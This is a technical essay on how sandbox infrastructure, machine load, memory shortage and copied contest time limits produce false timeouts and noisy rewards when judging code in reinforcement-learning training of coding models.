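Doubling the number of light sandboxes from 128 to 256 made preparation take almost six times as long and nearly tripled the time for computing the reward, the step that runs the tests. Correct work that finished comfortably within a time limit with 128 sandboxes could therefore time out with 256. When Yuan and colleagues spread the 256 sandboxes over two machines, preparation fell back to 21 seconds and the whole rollout to 259 seconds.

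The light sandbox was much faster than Docker up to 128 environments but slower at 256. The comparison covers only five steps, and Yuan and colleagues offer only a partial explanation, that Docker's background service takes over some of the scheduling. But the jump in time is typical of a saturated disk, where another request adds little delay until the disk reaches capacity and requests start to queue. The light sandbox already limits how many archives it unpacks at once, based on an assumed disk bandwidth of 2,000 MB per second.

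A nearly full disk can also slow programs down. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening while the team trained a model to work on software repositories. Each task came with a large container image (the files from which a container starts), and these images filled the sandbox machines' disks to about 95% at peak times. The machines then deleted old images almost continuously to make room. This slowed both the start of sandboxes and the work inside them, and timeouts spoiled 6% to 7% of all rollouts.

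The team changed the image manager to remove images early if upcoming steps were unlikely to need them. Disk use settled at about 60%, and the share of rollouts lost to timeouts fell below 1%. A longer time limit might have saved some of the lost rollouts, but it would have left the disks full, which was the cause of the timeouts.

The team first blamed its training algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit of a sample of early rollouts then found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. A separate bug, unrelated to machine speed, gave some tests the wrong environment variables and corrupted the results of another 6% to 7% of samples. After all the fixes, the overall error rate was below 2%.

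### Virtual machines and secure sandboxes

A rented cloud machine is usually a virtual machine that shares a physical host with others. If the provider allocates more virtual processors than the host has hardware threads, the virtual machines compete for those threads, as in the example of 96 programs on 48 cores. Even if a supervisor runs only 48 programs on its 48 virtual processors, they can still slow down, because the supervisor has no information about the other virtual machines on the host.

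Sandboxes can also slow down the programs inside them. In an ordinary container, a program's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, so a bug there could let hostile code escape. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary process and handles most system calls itself.

In 2019, Young and colleagues measured how much the gVisor sandbox slows system calls, using a call that only returns the time of day. The call took 0.29 microseconds in an ordinary container. In gVisor it took 0.63 microseconds when gVisor's own kernel handled it, 5.96 when it also needed the host kernel, and 45.5 when it needed the helper process that opens files. Opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took gVisor 518 microseconds, compared with 2.4 in an ordinary container. This affects Python in particular, since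 importing a library means opening many files. Imports usually took two to four times as long in gVisor, though they were sometimes faster than in the ordinary container when the library was in gVisor's in-memory file system.

These figures are seven years old, and gVisor has since introduced a faster way of intercepting calls (*Releasing Systrap*, 2023). An article about the payments company Ant, published by gVisor (2021), reports that interception takes about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. Most programs make too few calls for this to slow them much. After a round of optimization, the article reports, 70% of Ant's applications had an overhead below 1%, and another 25% stayed below 3%.

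Some contest programs make enough system calls for interception to slow them noticeably. C++ programmers often end each line of output in a way that forces the program to write it immediately, so printing 200,000 lines takes 200,000 system calls. At 800 nanoseconds each, interception alone takes 0.16 seconds, compared with 0.014 seconds for the calls when run natively. Under a one-second limit, that can fail a borderline solution, while a program that collects its output and writes it in a few large pieces is barely affected. gVisor's *Performance Guide* also says that the overhead falls mainly on programs dominated by system calls, and that it depends on the interception method. One fast method works poorly inside a virtual machine.

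gVisor's overhead affects every run that goes through it, so it isn't strictly noise. It becomes noise if only some runs of a program go through gVisor.

Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, compared verdicts rather than durations for 74,379 repository and command-line tasks, each run both in ordinary containers and under gVisor. At first, 86.78% passed in ordinary containers and 85.18% under gVisor. After they fixed a number of incompatibilities, the gVisor figure rose to 86.91%. Some of the differences they investigated came from timing, such as less precise clocks, irregular sleep durations, and tests in which two processes race each other. The similar totals are reassuring, but verdicts that changed in opposite directions can cancel out, and repository and command-line tasks rarely have time limits as tight as a contest's.

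A sandbox can create its own noisy neighbors. In one reported case, gVisor handled a system call differently from Linux, which made a terminal program in each agent's container check for input in an endless loop. The program used 96.6% of a core, compared with almost nothing in an ordinary container. The idle program's output would have looked normal, but the loops left fewer cores for everything else on the machine.

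Amazon's Firecracker runs a full guest operating system in a small virtual machine, or microVM, as *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* explains. The guest's own kernel answers a program's system calls, so they don't have to go through another process as they do in gVisor. But each sandbox has to boot a kernel and keep it in memory, and disk and network traffic still has to cross to the host. Tan and colleagues preferred gVisor partly because microVMs, in their account, need physical hosts, while gVisor also runs on ordinary rented virtual machines.

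### Too little memory

Timing noise most easily turns into resource failure when memory runs short. The kernel searches for memory it can reclaim and may move some data to disk, and programs slow down while they wait. If that doesn't free enough, the kernel kills a process. The same shortage can make a program pass its tests slowly, time out or crash, depending on when it happens.

Resource settings alone can change how coding agents score on a benchmark. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The scores at the two extremes differed by 6 percentage points. Extra resources, up to about three times what a task specifies, mainly prevented spurious failures. Resources beyond that let agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't, so the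 benchmark no longer measured quite the same thing.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted the method. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose time, processor and memory settings that didn't affect the results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

Timing noise may account for little of that 6-point gap. Rerunning a program on an otherwise idle machine can correct a wrong verdict caused by other programs slowing it down, but a program whose sandbox has too little memory will still fail.

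### Measurements on training machines

Chambon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from machines also used to train a model. They tested their local sandbox before switching to a remote service.

In one experiment, they ran the same 724 timing jobs with different amounts of artificial processor load on the machine.

| Added load, as a share of processor capacity | Jobs that did not finish | Share of all jobs |
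|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 41% |
| 50% | 485 | 67% |
| 100% | 531 | 73% |
| 200% | 613 | 85% |

Chambon and colleagues saw very slow runs, runs that ran out of memory, and general instability, but they don't give separate counts. The table therefore shows how often the sandbox broke down, which is not the same as the rate of false timeouts. Two in five jobs failed with no added load, so something was wrong before any artificial competition began. Failures rose most at 50% load, when about half the processor capacity should still have been free. Waiting for a core is unlikely to explain that rise on its own, but a shortage of memory or competition for caches and hardware threads might explain it.

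Another experiment comes closer to measuring timing noise alone. Chambon and colleagues repeatedly measured unchanged solutions to 23 problems, 425 times in all, with no training run happening at the same time. For each test, they ranked the solution's duration among stored durations of human solutions, from 0% for the fastest to 100% for the slowest, and then averaged the ranks over all of the problem's tests.

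The gap in average rank between a problem's best and worst rerun had a mean of 41.2 percentage points, and was 73.7 for the worst problem, even though the code was the same every time. The same program could look clearly fast in one rerun and mediocre or slow in another.

The 41-point figure compares extremes, and the gap between extremes tends to grow with the number of reruns. Each problem had about 18 reruns, and the standard deviation within a problem averaged 11 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, two random reruns would differ by about 12 points on average, which is still enough to move many solutions across a cutoff such as the fastest 30%. Many human solutions also take almost the same time, so a delay of a few milliseconds can change a program's rank substantially.

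Problems in this dataset have around 120 such tests on average. If each test had its own independent delay, averaging over the tests would cancel most of the noise. A deviation of 11 points suggests instead that something slowed down or sped up large parts of a rerun together. Adding more tests does little to reduce the noise when the machine is slow for the whole rerun.

The disturbance was also uneven. Chambon and colleagues reran human solutions locally to check whether the tests that took longest in the stored data still took longest. On 18 of the 22 problems with enough data, the answer changed between reruns, with the heavier tests sometimes appearing to take less time than the lighter ones.

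Finally, they tried training with the local sandbox. They took eight existing configurations for a 7-billion-parameter model, switched test execution from the remote service to the training machines, and aimed for 5,000 steps each. The seven that included large tests designed to reveal slow programs all broke down after 160 to 1,620 steps, having used up their six launch attempts and 12 to 32 hours.

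These runs were four to eight times slower than their remote counterparts. In the worst case, the model waited 355 seconds per step for data, compared with less than 10 seconds in the matching remote runs. But the runs ended because the test programs used up memory on the machines that held the model. The kernel then killed processes, and the machines lost contact with one another. The seven breakdowns are therefore evidence of resource failure and provide little evidence about what noisy rewards do to a model.

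Chambon and colleagues note that fewer simultaneous rollouts, fewer tests or larger machines would probably have prevented some of the crashes but made training even slower. The eighth configuration, which rewarded only correctness and left out the large tests, finished normally on the same local sandbox.

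## How a small timing error changes a verdict

A timing error changes a verdict only if it is larger than the gap between the program's true running time and the limit. The number of wrong verdicts depends on how large the errors are, how many tests a program has to pass, and how many programs run close to the limit.

### Proportional and fixed errors

Chambon and colleagues describe a measured duration with a simple model:

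observed time = true time × (1 + proportional error) + fixed error

The true time is how long the program takes on a given test in one stable execution environment. Both errors vary randomly from run to run. The proportional error grows with the amount of work. For example, a lower clock speed or another program on the same machine that fills the shared cache slows a program for as long as it runs. The fixed error is about the same size for short and long programs. It includes delays in sending a program to a machine, starting it and noticing that it has finished.

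Some delays look fixed or proportional depending on how long the program runs. On an overloaded machine, a very short program may wait for a core once, so its delay looks fixed, while a long one waits repeatedly, so its delay looks proportional to its running time.

The fixed error is larger than the proportional error on short tests. Suppose the proportional error is typically 5% of the running time and the fixed error 50 milliseconds. The two are equal for a program that takes one second. The proportional error is 5 milliseconds for a program that takes 0.1 seconds, a tenth of the fixed error, and 500 milliseconds for one that takes ten seconds, ten times the fixed error.

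Chambon and colleagues did not measure the two errors separately, but they have a rough idea of the size of the fixed one because they found a constant offset of 53 milliseconds between old and new measurements from their execution service. An error of that size would make up at least half of the measured duration in 75.9% of runs on LiveCodeBench, whose tests are mostly short, and in 52.4% of runs on their own larger tests. An error of 100 milliseconds would exceed the measured duration in 68.8% of runs on LiveCodeBench and 46.3% of runs on the larger tests.

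Errors this large ruin fine comparisons of speed, but they rarely cause timeouts under a generous limit.

### The chance of a false timeout

A correct program times out falsely if its error exceeds the time it has left. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the chance depends on a single ratio:

z = (limit − true time) / standard deviation of the error

The standard deviation is the typical size of the error. The larger z is, the less likely a timeout becomes.

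A program with a true time of 1.90 seconds and a limit of 2.00 seconds has a margin of 0.10 seconds. If the proportional error has a standard deviation of 5%, or 0.095 seconds, the limit is about 1.05 standard deviations above the true time. If the error also follows a bell curve, the program fails this test about 15% of the time. Adding an independent fixed error with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds would raise the chance only to about 18%, because independent errors partly cancel.

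The chance of a wrong verdict depends heavily on how the timing error grows with running time, which developers often don't know. When Chambon and colleagues repeated identical runs on their execution service, the durations had an average standard deviation of 12.4 milliseconds, or 9.1% of the duration. Most runs were short, with a median of about 0.11 seconds. If the error stays the same size as running time increases, a standard deviation of 12.4 milliseconds would almost never push a 1.90-second program over the limit, but if it grows in proportion to running time, a standard deviation of 9.1% would do so 28% of the time. Measurements of short runs can't show which assumption is closer to the truth for long ones.

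### How the risk adds up over many tests

Under an all-or-nothing reward, one timeout fails the whole program. Suppose the program above has ten tests that each take 1.90 seconds. If the errors are independent, its probability of passing all ten is 0.854^10, or about 21%. It fails in the other 79% of attempts, even though it meets the limit on every test under the intended conditions.

If the error instead comes from one slowdown that affects all ten tests equally, the tests either all exceed the limit or all pass. The chance of failure therefore stays at 15%, the same as for a single test.

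| True time of each test | One test, or ten with a shared slowdown | Ten tests with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 s | 0.02% fail | 0.2% fail |
| 1.80 s | 1.3% fail | 12% fail |
| 1.90 s | 15% fail | 79% fail |
| 1.95 s | 30% fail | 97% fail |
| 2.10 s | 83% fail | Almost all fail |

The last row shows the opposite error. A program that takes 2.10 seconds is too slow, but it passes a single test 17% of the time. With ten independent tests, it would have to pass all ten by luck. Adding heavy tests therefore makes false passes rarer and false timeouts more common, which has much the same effect as lowering the limit. A program has an even chance of passing ten such tests if each takes 1.86 seconds, and of passing 100 if each takes about 1.78 seconds.

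Real timing errors are usually part shared and part independent. If half of the variance came from a shared slowdown and half from independent errors, the program with ten 1.90-second tests would fail about 51% of the time. The distinction also matters for experiments on noisy rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately flip test results during training and treat independent errors on single tests separately from errors that affect all of a rollout's tests.

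In general, if each test has an independent chance f of a false failure, a correct program with n tests fails with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Chambon and colleagues apply this formula to infrastructure failures, where the execution service returns no usable result, rather than to timeouts. With a failure rate of 0.1% per test and 150 tests, 13.9% of correct programs would have at least one failure. With a rate of 2% and 30 tests, 45.5% would. They note that assuming independence is a simplification, since failures in their own training runs came in short bursts. At the same average rate, bursts affect fewer programs because many of the failures hit the same ones.

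For timeouts, n is usually much smaller than the number of tests. A problem may have 150 tests, of which only three take more than a tenth of the time limit. Ordinary timing variation can't push the other 147 past the limit, so they add almost nothing to the risk.

A rare long stall can fail even a program that normally runs well within the time limit, because it can hit any test. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a setup where problems have hundreds of tests on average and a program gets a reward of −1 if it exceeds 15 seconds on any of them. Few correct programs come near that limit. But if a machine stalled for 15 seconds on one test in 10,000, a correct program with 300 tests would fail about 3% of the time. Nous Research runs all of a program's tests in one container, so a slow container would probably delay many of them together, making the true figure lower.

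### Delays do not follow a bell curve

The bell curve describes real timing errors poorly, though it makes the calculation easy. In *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, Chen and Revels (2016) timed four small programs written in Julia and averaged 10,000 measurements at a time. If the errors had been independent and moderate in size, these averages would have formed a narrow bell curve, but none of the four programs produced one. Some sets of averages clustered around two values, some had extreme outliers, and some drifted upward during the experiment.

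Chen and Revels model outside disturbances as extra instructions mixed in with the program's own, so disturbances can only add time. (A higher clock speed can shorten a run, but they assume that the operator has fixed the power settings.) The average of many runs therefore tends to overestimate the program's undisturbed running time, and more runs don't necessarily help.

If the developers meant the time limit for an idle machine, such delays can only cause false timeouts. If they meant it for a machine under normal load, a program that is slightly too slow can also pass falsely when the load is lighter than normal.

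Timing errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very long delays are much more common than a bell curve would predict. If timing errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, a test that takes 1.50 seconds would have less than one chance in ten billion of exceeding the two-second limit. But if one run in 1,000 stalls for more than half a second, the test times out once in 1,000 runs, and a program with 100 such tests fails almost 10% of the time. For programs comfortably within the limit, the everyday spread of running times is a poor guide to the risk of a timeout, so an operator has to count the rare stalls instead.

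### Why a time limit is bad at comparing speeds

In a simulation by Chambon and colleagues, a time limit was barely better than chance at picking the faster of two correct programs. The simulation also shows why time limits work so badly on short tests.

The simulation used two families of problems. In one, modeled on LiveCodeBench, a problem has 35 tests, which typically take about 0.1 seconds. In the other, a problem has 122 tests, which typically take about 2.7 seconds. On average, one program takes 10% less than the typical time and the other takes 10% more, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap varies between tests, so the program that is slower on average is faster on about one test in six.

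The paper compares two ways of choosing a winner between two programs. The timeout rule picks a program if it meets the time limit on all its tests and the other doesn't. If both pass or both fail, they tie. The comparison rule picks the program that was faster on more of the tests.

With fixed timing errors of around 100 milliseconds on the short tests, the timeout rule was right only about 55% of the time, even with the best possible time limit. The comparison rule did clearly better.

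The timeout rule fails first because it depends on each program's single slowest measurement. On a short problem, the slowest of the 35 tests takes roughly 0.3 seconds, and the two programs differ by about 0.06 seconds on that measurement. A random delay of 0.1 seconds can easily reverse their order, and it can occur in any of the 35 tests. On a long problem, the slowest test takes almost ten seconds and the programs differ by about two seconds, so the same delay rarely changes their order.

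The comparison rule uses all the tests. On a typical short test, the faster program wins only about 56% of the time when random timing errors have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. But if the errors are independent, a majority of 35 tests is right about three-quarters of the time, and a majority of 122 is right almost nine times in ten. Extra tests help the timeout rule much less on short problems.

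When the errors were proportional instead of fixed, both rules gradually became less accurate, and the difference between them was modest. Comparing therefore helps most on short tests with fixed delays.

The simulation probably overstates how much larger tests help. Human solutions took an average of 0.33 seconds on the large tests in the training data that Chambon and colleagues built, compared with a typical 2.7 seconds in the simulated family. On many of the real large tests, a 100-millisecond delay could still hide a 20% difference.

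Comparisons have another advantage if both programs run under the same conditions. Melis (2026) argues in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* that repeated runs can't reliably reveal a program's absolute speed, because they depend on conditions that nobody fully observes or controls, such as room temperature. But if those conditions affect both programs in the same way, subtracting one program's time from the other's cancels their effect.

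Suppose two programs take 1.80 and 1.90 seconds, and a warm processor then slows both by 10%, to 1.98 and 2.09 seconds. Their order is the same, but the slower one now fails a two-second limit it would have passed. Comparing the programs with each other cancels this shared slowdown but not delays that hit only one of them, so a comparison needs many tests or repeated runs to average those delays out.

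### How many programs are close to the limit

The simulation starts with two programs of similar speed, the hardest case for a time limit. In ordinary code training, a limit mostly has to separate efficient algorithms from ones many times slower. Available evidence suggests few programs fall in between, at least on common benchmarks with generous limits.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from three contest sites, with an average of about 17 tests per problem to keep evaluation thorough but quick. (The later selection that Chambon and colleagues use has about 35.) According to an early version of LiveCodeBench's instructions, time limits can shift the pass@1 score, the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt, by less than 0.3 percentage points. A later version, in the copy that NVIDIA distributes, raises this to less than 0.5 points. Both versions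 tell users who see larger variation to run fewer evaluation processes at once or raise the time limit. This advice makes sense only if programs running in parallel slow each other down enough to change verdicts.

Half a point on 400 problems is a net change of two verdicts. That is small compared with the usual differences between models, but more than two verdicts may be wrong. If three correct programs falsely time out and three slow ones falsely pass, the score stays the same although six verdicts are wrong. This hardly matters for a benchmark, which reports the average, but in training each of the six rollouts gets the wrong reward.

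Chambon and colleagues found that the time limit has little effect on LiveCodeBench scores over a wide range. They reran solutions from eight versions of a model and applied limits from 10 seconds down to 0.1. The version they had trained only for correctness scored 44.2% with a limit of 10 seconds, 43.6% with 5 seconds and 42.0% with 2 seconds. Cutting the limit from 10 seconds to 2 lowered this version's score by 2.2 points and the other seven versions' scores by between 0.4 and 1.5 points. Very few correct solutions have a slowest test that takes between 2 and 10 seconds, so a modest timing error in that range changes few verdicts.

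Zheng and colleagues reran failed programs with 100 times the time budget. The table breaks down the results on hard LiveCodeBench problems for models whose training reward required passing every test. One kind of model only reasoned before answering, another could also run Python code, and the third worked in a terminal.

| Result of the rerun | Reasoning only | With Python | In a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
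| Programs rerun | 104 | 89 | 69 |
| Passed every test | 34.6% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| Wrong answer | 2.9% | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| Out of memory | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| Still timed out | 49.0% | 41.6% | 52.2% |
| Other | 4.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

About a third of the programs were correct, and around half were still too slow. The programs that ran out of memory are easy to misjudge because their original verdict was often a timeout. The time limit had stopped them before they used up the memory, and a faster or quieter machine would only have made them crash sooner.

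Zheng and colleagues then had a language model judge the programs that the rerun hadn't settled. From both steps, they concluded that 20% to 32% of the failures in the table came from programs with a bug that the resource limit had hidden.

The rerun doesn't show how many programs were close to the limit, since a program that needs 1.05 times the limit and one that needs 95 times the limit both pass. A second rerun with, say, 1.2 times the limit would separate them.

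Even so, the results set a rough upper bound on the share of false timeouts, because a correct program that failed through noise should pass when given 100 times as much time. For the reasoning-only model in the table, 8.7% of attempts at hard problems exceeded a resource limit. If about a third of those were correct, at most around 3% of all attempts at hard problems were false timeouts. The real share is probably much lower, since many of the correct programs were presumably several times too slow.

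### When noise decides the outcome

Chambon and colleagues' scores at different time limits allow an estimate of the effect of a timing error at each limit. The table uses the version of the model trained only for correctness. The losses are rough estimates because they assume that running times are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between each limit and the next lower one tested.

| Time limit | Score | Loss if every run takes 10% longer | Loss if every run takes 50 ms longer |
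|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 44.2% | 0.1 points | Less than 0.01 points |
| 2 s | 42.0% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 1 s | 40.1% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.2 s | 34.4% | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |

A 10% slowdown and a 50-millisecond delay both matter little with a ten-second limit. As the limit falls, the slowdown causes somewhat more wrong verdicts, because more programs have running times near the limit. The effect of the delay grows much faster, because 50 milliseconds is a quarter of a 0.2-second limit but only 0.5% of a ten-second one. A developer who tightens the limit on short tests to reward speed therefore measures the machine's delays as well as the code.

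Larger tests make fixed delays a smaller share of the running time, but they also bring more running times close to an ordinary limit. In the training data of Chambon and colleagues, only 0.42% of the original tests took human solutions more than a second, compared with 6.87% of the larger tests they added. A training set with many large tests and a limit of one or two seconds may therefore be more sensitive to noise than the LiveCodeBench results suggest.

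Timing noise rarely changes a verdict when correct solutions finish in a small fraction of the time limit and slow algorithms exceed it many times over. It can change the verdict when a correct solution needs most of the limit, which is more likely if the limit is tight, the tests are large, or the program is in a slow language such as Python. A limit can be too tight if the developers copied it from a contest that ran solutions on a faster machine.

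## Time limits carried from one machine to another

A contest's time limit is set for one judge's machine, compilers and settings. A developer who copies the limit into a training sandbox changes all three, so each program uses a different share of the limit than it did in the contest. Unlike the random errors that make one run longer than the next, this shift is roughly the same on every run, so rerunning a program doesn't reveal it and averaging many runs doesn't remove it.

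### How problem setters choose a limit

Problem setters usually write several solutions, time them on the judge's own machine, and place the limit between the good ones and the slow ones. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for sharing contest problems between judges, expresses this as two conditions:

2.0 × slowest accepted solution ≤ time limit

1.5 × time limit ≤ fastest solution that should time out

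The factors 2.0 and 1.5 are defaults that setters can change. The default limit is the smallest whole number of seconds that meets both conditions. If the slowest accepted solution takes 0.6 seconds, the limit has to be at least 1.2 seconds, which rounds up to 2, so every solution that should time out has to take at least 3 seconds. If one of them takes only 2.4 seconds, no whole number works, which is an error under the format. The setters could then allow fractions of a second, since 1.5 would meet both conditions, or write larger tests that separate the solutions more clearly.

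Setters don't have to supply a slow solution. Without one, only the first condition applies, and nothing confirms that the limit rejects any inefficient program.

The practice of setting a time limit as a multiple of a solution's running time is older and less strict than the specification. Under a post by the user w0rth_it on Codeforces, a large contest site, one commenter recommends at least twice the running time of the author's solution, and another recommends about three times that of a well-optimized model solution. According to ICPC's *Problem Package Format Specification*, official contests of the ICPC, the main university competition, use a restricted version of the Kattis format. Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) lists revised rules for the multipliers in version 2025-09.

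### A machine 1.5 times slower or faster

Under the two Kattis conditions, the fastest solution that should fail takes at least three times as long as the slowest accepted one. A problem that only just meets them might have an accepted solution that takes 0.50 seconds, a slow one that takes 1.50 seconds and a limit of 1.00 second. Two more programs, which the setters never saw, might take 0.80 and 1.20 seconds on the judge. The table shows what happens if a developer keeps the 1.00-second limit on other machines.

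| Program | On the judge | 1.5 times slower | 1.5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setters' slowest accepted solution | 0.50 s, passes | 0.75 s, passes | 0.33 s, passes |
| Correct but clumsier program | 0.80 s, passes | 1.20 s, times out | 0.53 s, passes |
| Somewhat inefficient program | 1.20 s, times out | 1.80 s, times out | 0.80 s, passes |
| Setters' fastest slow solution | 1.50 s, times out | 2.25 s, times out | 1.00 s, at the limit |

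On the slower machine, every program that takes between 0.67 and 1.00 seconds on the judge gets a false timeout. The accepted solution still passes, but its margin shrinks from a factor of 2 to 1.33, which leaves less room for random delays. On the faster machine, every program that takes between 1.00 and 1.50 seconds on the judge gets a false pass, and the solution the setters wrote to be rejected becomes borderline.

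A developer who tests the copied limit only with the setters' solutions would miss most of this damage. The setters' accepted solution passes on all three machines, so the limit would appear to still work.

### Why the same program changes speed

A processor with a higher clock speed shortens most runs, but by different factors. A program that mostly does arithmetic benefits from a faster core, while one that often waits for main memory benefits more from a larger cache or faster memory. Two programs that take the same time on the judge can therefore take different times on the training machine.

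For languages such as C++, running time depends on how the code is compiled. Contest judges normally turn on compiler optimization, which removes redundant steps and keeps values in registers. The same source code can run several times slower in a sandbox that compiles without it. The library version can also affect running time, since sorting or input functions may change between releases.

The choice of Python interpreter also affects running time. Version 3.11 of the standard interpreter was about 25% faster than 3.10 on the Python developers' benchmark suite, though the gain varied widely between programs. PyPy, an alternative interpreter that many contest sites offer, compiles frequently used code while the program runs and can be many times faster on long loops. A time limit set for PyPy can be impossible to meet with the standard interpreter.

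The largest shift in running time usually comes from the programming language. A plain loop in Python often takes tens of times as long as in C++, far more than the factor of two that a setter leaves above the accepted solutions. Whether a Python program can finish in time depends partly on which solutions the setters timed. Under the Kattis rule, one accepted Python solution raises the limit for everyone, but if all the accepted solutions are in C++, the rule makes no allowance for Python.

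When Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose a programming language in *CodeElo*, a benchmark of contest programming, nearly all chose Python more than 95% of the time, whereas 201 of 250 sampled human submissions were in C++. When the prompt named a language, every model in the comparison earned a higher rating with C++. Quan and colleagues attribute this to running time, which is plausible, but the models may also have learned contest techniques mainly from C++ examples.

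The same code can run at different speeds even on two established judges. The Codeforces user TimDee reports that a solution to a problem from the 2018 International Olympiad in Informatics took 2 seconds on oj.uz but exceeded a 3-second limit on Codeforces. If the tests were the same, the program took at least 1.5 times as long on Codeforces. The post doesn't establish a cause, and the user had expected Codeforces to be faster.

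Changing the sandbox can also change verdicts. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran stored Python solutions to 1,000 contest problems in two sandboxes. 821 passed in Firejail, a common Linux sandbox, and 858 passed in the team's own. On 8,234 problems, the counts were 6,851 and 7,058. They mention both slow execution and compilation problems in earlier sandboxes but don't count them separately, so timing may explain only part of the difference.

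### Copying or scaling the published limit

The simplest approach is to keep the contest's limit. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes an offline imitation of the Codeforces judge that applied the published time and memory limits to its own runs. It was still less strict than the real judge, because the dataset lacked large tests and many slow programs passed. A published limit is meaningful only with the tests that the setters chose it for.

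Copied limits can also distort the tests. Fu and colleagues ran two reference solutions on each new input they generated, enforced the published limits, and kept the input only if the two outputs agreed. They sent errors, including timeouts, back to a language model, which rewrote the program that generated the inputs. On a machine slower than the original judge, the reference solutions would time out on some valid heavy inputs, so this procedure would discard those inputs. The remaining tests would be lighter and therefore worse at catching inefficient programs.

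A developer can correct for a known difference in speed by scaling the time limit. Codeforces made a similar correction when it upgraded its judging servers. For old problems whose limits nobody had revised, it doubles the measured time, so a run of 400 milliseconds counts as 800, which has the same effect as halving the limit.

Scaling time limits by one factor per machine is adequate when the limits are long and all programs speed up by similar amounts. Choosing that factor is harder in training, because the developer often doesn't know what hardware the original judge used. The factor should also depend on the language. If a developer multiplies a one-second limit by 30 to give Python programs enough time, and applies the same limit to C++, a C++ program can take 30 times as long as the contest allowed.

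### Timing a reference solution on the local machine

If a correct reference solution is available, the developer can time it on the machine that will run the tests and set the limit at a multiple of that time, so the original judge's hardware no longer matters. Suppose the reference takes 0.5 seconds, the limit is four times that, and a candidate takes 1.2 seconds. On a machine 1.5 times slower, the reference takes 0.75 seconds, the limit rises from 2 seconds to 3, and the candidate takes 1.8 seconds. The candidate uses 60% of the limit on both machines.

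Two current rules follow this approach but add a minimum. EvalPlus, a tool that checks generated code on hundreds of tests per task, uses this limit by default, according to EvalPlus' *Program Execution*:

limit = max(1 s, 4 × reference time)

Li and colleagues use a smaller multiple with a higher minimum and a maximum in their reinforcement learning runs:

limit = clamp(3 × reference time, 10 s, 30 s)

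The clamp function keeps the limit between 10 and 30 seconds. A problem without a reference solution gets 10 seconds. Li and colleagues say the rule follows standard contest practice, but the 10-second minimum makes it far more lenient than a typical contest limit. The table shows how much slower than the reference a program can be and still pass.

| Reference time | EvalPlus limit | Allowed slowdown | Li and colleagues' limit | Allowed slowdown |
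|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1 s | 20 times | 10 s | 200 times |
| 0.5 s | 2 s | 4 times | 10 s | 20 times |
| 2 s | 8 s | 4 times | 10 s | 5 times |
| 5 s | 20 s | 4 times | 15 s | 3 times |
| 15 s | 60 s | 4 times | 30 s | 2 times |

The EvalPlus minimum applies to references that run in under 0.25 seconds, and the minimum of Li and colleagues applies to those under 3.33 seconds. For most contest problems, the rule of Li and colleagues is therefore a fixed limit of 10 seconds. Their 30-second maximum reduces the allowed slowdown to less than three when the reference takes more than 10 seconds, and a reference that takes more than 30 seconds would fail its own limit.

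A reference-based limit corrects for a different processor, but it corrects for a different interpreter or compiler only if the reference and the candidate use the same language. If the reference is in C++ and the model writes Python, a factor of three or four is too small, and correct programs pass light tests only because of the minimum limit. The limit also reflects any peculiarity of the reference, so it is loose if the reference is clumsy and tight if it is highly optimized.

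The limit is also too tight if the developer times the reference on an idle machine and runs candidates on a crowded one, by however much the crowding slows programs down. Timing the reference once during a stall makes the limit too loose. EvalPlus advises users who see widely varying results on a slow machine to raise both the minimum time limit and the multiple of the reference time. It also warns against overloading the machine, for example by running 64 processes on four cores.

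Neither rule uses a solution that should fail. Kattis recommends storing multipliers instead of a limit in seconds because they are more future-proof, and a judge that does this can time the stored solutions again after an upgrade. If the slow solution now finishes too close to the accepted one, the second condition fails and the setters find out. A developer who has only a correct reference solution can check that the limit is long enough for it to pass, but can't check whether the limit is short enough to reject solutions that are too slow.

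### What a generous limit does to efficiency tests

Another option is to ignore the published limits and give every problem the same long limit. Nous Research, for example, allows 15 seconds per test. This approach requires no reference solutions or knowledge of the original judge, and if correct programs finish in a tenth of a second, it hardly matters that a machine is twice as slow as planned.

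A longer time limit lets inefficient programs pass more often, and how much more often depends on the tests. If the program from the CSES problem that compares every pair of values in a list makes 100 million comparisons per second, it can finish a list of about 14,000 different values in one second, about 45,000 in 10 seconds, and about 77,000 in 30 seconds. The work grows with the square of the list's length, so a limit ten times as long only allows a list √10, or about 3.2, times as long.

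If the largest test has 200,000 values, all three limits reject the program. If it has 20,000, the program needs two seconds, so only the one-second limit rejects it. A developer can offset a tenfold longer limit by making the lists a little over three times as long. For an algorithm whose work doubles with each additional item, adding three or four items is enough.

A program that uses the right algorithm inefficiently might take eight times as long as the reference solution at every input size, so larger inputs don't increase its relative slowdown. With a minimum time limit of 10 seconds, it passes whenever the reference takes less than 1.25 seconds. A contest limit set at twice the running time of the slowest accepted solution would probably reject it. Eight times slower may be good enough if the model is being trained to write correct programs with sensible algorithms, but not if it is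 being trained to write fast code.

### Submitting to the original judge

Quan and colleagues avoid transferring time limits between machines by having Codeforces judge the programs. A bot submits each program to the site and reads the verdict, so the machine, compiler and time limit are the same as those for human contestants.

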